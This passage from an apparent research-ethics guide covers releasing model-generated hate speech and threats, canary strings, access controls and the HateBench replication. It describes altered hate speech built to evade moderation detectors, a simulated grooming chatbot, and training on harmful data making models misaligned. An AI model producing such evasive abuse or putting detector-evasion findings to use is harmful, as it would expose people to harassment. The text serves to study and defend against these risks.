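Researchers can reasonably keep the messages for a fixed period, such as three years after publication, so that they can answer questions about doubtful labels, and then delete the text but keep the labels and scores. Deleting everything on publication day would be safest, but it would make those questions impossible to answer. The platform should also agree to a deletion date for its copies.

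### Marking the text and keeping it out of training data

If a generated threat leaked, it could frighten someone into going to the police, so every record should state that a model wrote the message for research and give a contact address. This notice should be in a separate field, because a detector trained on messages that include it could learn to recognise the notice instead of the abuse. However, anyone who copies only the message will lose the notice.

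Some researchers add a canary string, a long random code that appears nowhere else, to every file. AI developers can search for the code and leave those files out of their training data. If a model can complete the code from its first half, it has probably trained on the file. But a canary string only keeps files out of training data if developers look for it, so putting the files behind a login that web crawlers can't get past is safer.

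The University of Bamberg asks researchers not to let closed models such as ChatGPT or Claude train on its data, because the models would then give unreliable results on it. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites experiments in which further training on harmful content or incorrect advice made models misbehave on unrelated subjects. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) cites evidence that this misbehaviour spreads more easily when the text has a synthetic request-and-answer structure or phrasing typical of a model. Developers can't rely on filters to remove all text that causes this, since Balcells Obeso and colleagues showed in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (October 2026) that training data can pass safety screening and still make a model misaligned.

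A few hundred messages would probably have little effect among the trillions of tokens in a developer's main training data. They could do more harm if somebody used them for further training, and a file that pairs each prompt with its reply is ready for that use. This is another reason to store prompts and replies separately.

### What four releases protect

*HateBench* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) produced the collection that Becker and colleagues later tried to replicate. The table compares the *HateBench* release with three others.

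| Released by | What they restrict | What this makes harder | What outsiders can't readily check |
|---|---|---|---|
| An and colleagues | Full code, model, prompts and data | Running a ready-made grooming chatbot | Whether the conversations really reach the last stage |
| Zhang and colleagues | Most of the 791,283 texts | Reusing the whole collection | Labels on the unreleased texts |
| Shen and colleagues | Data and attack code, available on request | Attacking detectors in use | How they labelled refusals |
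| Becker and colleagues | Code and data, available on request | Casual reuse of the hate speech | Individual labels, until they get access |

An and colleagues withhold the most. They check the identity of anyone who requests access, limit use to research and education, and promise to release only selected code and data, with the sensitive material removed. Their paper also omits the instructions that give the simulated groomer its role and goals. This caution is justified, but it prevents readers from resolving a conflict in the results. The software's own record showed that 91% of the best version's conversations ended in the last stage of grooming. A separate classifier, trained only on the original chat logs, gave 19% both for that version and for a rival that had reached 64% by the software's record.

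An and colleagues explain that the software records which stage was selected, while the classifier labels what the messages express, so they treat the two measures as complementary. They may be right, but the 91% means much less if most of the conversations don't read like the last stage. Two outside experts could read 30 randomly selected conversations under supervision, and the researchers could publish the experts' counts without releasing any messages.

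Zhang and colleagues are more open, releasing the pipeline's code, the selected speaker profiles and part of the training set. They promise to set responsible-use terms and not to release an unrestricted tool for generating hate speech. They also promise to sanitise the prompt templates in the code, but this protects very little because the paper prints a template. Withholding most of the texts does little to prevent misuse, because generating them all took only about $120 in fees and 40 hours on a graphics processor. The released profiles include guesses about real people who posted on 4chan.

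This openness lets other researchers check a discrepancy in the paper's results. In its table, more varied data raises a detector's average F1 by 8.1 points with 2,000 training texts, but the body text gives the gain as 1.7 points, possibly from an earlier run. Researchers can use the code to repeat the experiment, although they may have to regenerate some of the data.

Access controls vary in strictness. Users of *HarmProfile* must log in, share their contact details and accept its conditions. The request form for *HateBench* (2025) requires an institutional email address and a promise to use the files only for research. Such an address shows where somebody works or studies, but it doesn't rule out misuse, since a student who wants to harass a classmate would have one too. Access controls need to cover every copy of a dataset, because people will use whichever site has the easier terms.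 In 2025 TrustAIRLab, the group behind *HateBench*, also listed the dataset on the sharing site Hugging Face.

### What the HateBench replicators could and could not check

Becker and colleagues found a flaw in the original study because the original team had shared some of its material. The team had tested whether altered hate speech could get past detectors, using 120 texts that the detectors already flagged. For OpenAI's moderation model, it counted a text as flagged if it scored at least 0.055, but counted an altered text as a successful evasion if it scored below 0.37. Six of the 120 texts would therefore have counted as successes without any alteration. On a fresh random sample, the success rate was about 6 percentage points lower on average, although chance may explain part of that drop.

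Other checks were much harder. The shared package did not include the code for generating and labelling the texts, so Becker and colleagues had to write their own. The paper also omitted the thresholds, the scores above which each detector counts a text as hate speech. After contacting the original authors, the replicators worked out the thresholds from the published scores, but they used their own thresholds to compare the detectors. Nearly every detector then wrongly flagged many harmless texts about gay people. This did not happen when they reran the test on the original results, so they concluded that their thresholds had caused the problem. A short list of thresholds in the original paper would have made the comparison much easier and given an abuser little help.

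The replicators could not explain the change in OPT's results without the missing refusals. Most refusals contain only an apology or an explanation, so the missing ones were among the safest texts in the project to publish, and withholding them protected almost nobody.

### What researchers can publish safely

Researchers can let others check much of a study without releasing harmful text.

| What to publish | What others can check | What to remove first |
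|---|---|---|
| Requests and refusals by severity, target group and model | Whether refusals distorted the sample | Nothing |
| Refused replies | Whether the judge recognised refusals | Prompts, and replies that partly comply |
| Labels, detector scores and thresholds for each message | Detection rates and differences between groups | The messages and detailed scenarios |
| Each rater's results | Whether an average hides disagreement | Names |
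| Model versions, settings and dates | Whether a repeat uses the same model | Account details |
| Code | Errors in the analysis | Prompts, replaced by harmless ones so that the code still runs |

The *HateBench* package includes a file with each text's label and its scores from six detectors. Anyone with access can recompute the main detector comparisons in a minute or two on an ordinary computer, and Shen and colleagues see no security risk in doing so. Other researchers could recompute those detectors' results on the generated texts from a public copy of the file with the texts and prompts removed.

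Results for individual raters can be just as informative. In An and colleagues' table of individual results, one rater judged none of the grooming excerpts human-like, while the other rater in the pair judged all of them human-like. The overall figure of 81.6% alone would have hidden this disagreement, which readers can see in the table without reading any of the conversations.

Somebody has to read a message labelled "severe" to judge whether it would frighten anybody, because scores and counts can't show that. The university team could let approved researchers read a sample on its own machines without taking copies. It could also run other people's detectors on the messages and return only the scores. This takes staff time, and outsiders have to trust the team to run their software properly, but no new copies leave the university.

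Scores alone can reveal what a detector misses, so researchers should show them to its owner before publication. Shen and colleagues sent their paper and labelled dataset to OpenAI, Google's Jigsaw unit and the developers of the open-source detectors. Becker and colleagues did not notify the owners again, because their findings were so similar to Shen's. The university team has a new result, so it should give the platform time to respond before publishing. It should report detection rates by severity rather than list the scenarios the detector missed.

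### A reporting template

A one-page record can give readers the facts they need to judge such a study. The example below uses invented results for the university team. In it, the team stopped after 1,000 severe requests with fewer than the 385 messages it wanted, and asked the helpline workers to write more.

| Item | The team's entry |
|---|---|
| Purpose | To measure how well one platform's detector catches abusive private messages. The platform has agreed to adjust it if it misses too many severe ones. |
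| Legal basis | University lawyers reviewed the prompts and the planned content. The study excludes sexual content and messages to children. Both models' licences permit the work. |
| Approval | Ethics committee, 12 October 2026. A less restricted model or a new target group needs fresh approval. |
| Model and date | Two unrelated open-weight models, 2–13 November 2026, with half the messages from each. The public file lists versions, settings and checksums. |
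| Content limits | Insults and threats allowed. No real people, and no usable methods for tracking someone or breaking in. |
| Refusals by category | Mild: 20 of 405 requests. Moderate: 165 of 550. Severe: 800 of 1,000. One attempt per request. The public file gives the figures for each model. |
| Human checks | Three people rated 400 generated messages and 40 by helpline workers, in random order and without labels. They rated 100 of the 200 messages requested as severe as severe, and 36 of the helpline workers' 40. |
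| Comparison with real data | None. The detector caught 38 of the helpline workers' first 40 messages, and 30 of another 40 that they wrote to replace refused requests. |
| Exposure of staff | 1,320 readings by the three raters and 200 by two helpline workers in the pilot, all in short sessions. Everyone had access to support. |
| Release terms | Public: counts, ratings, scores, and code without prompts. Platform only: copies of the missed messages. Approved researchers: supervised reading. The team deletes messages and prompts three years after publication. |
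| Claims not supported | What share of real abusers' messages the detector catches, how it handles threats that rely on a long shared history, and how it would perform on messages to children. |

The entry on staff exposure records that support was available but omits who used it. With only three raters, even reporting that one person asked for counselling could identify that person to colleagues.

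The team should record the purpose, legal basis, approval, models and content limits before it sends the first request, and date any later change. If it loosens a limit halfway through because the messages seem too mild, readers can then compare the detector's results on messages generated before and after the change.
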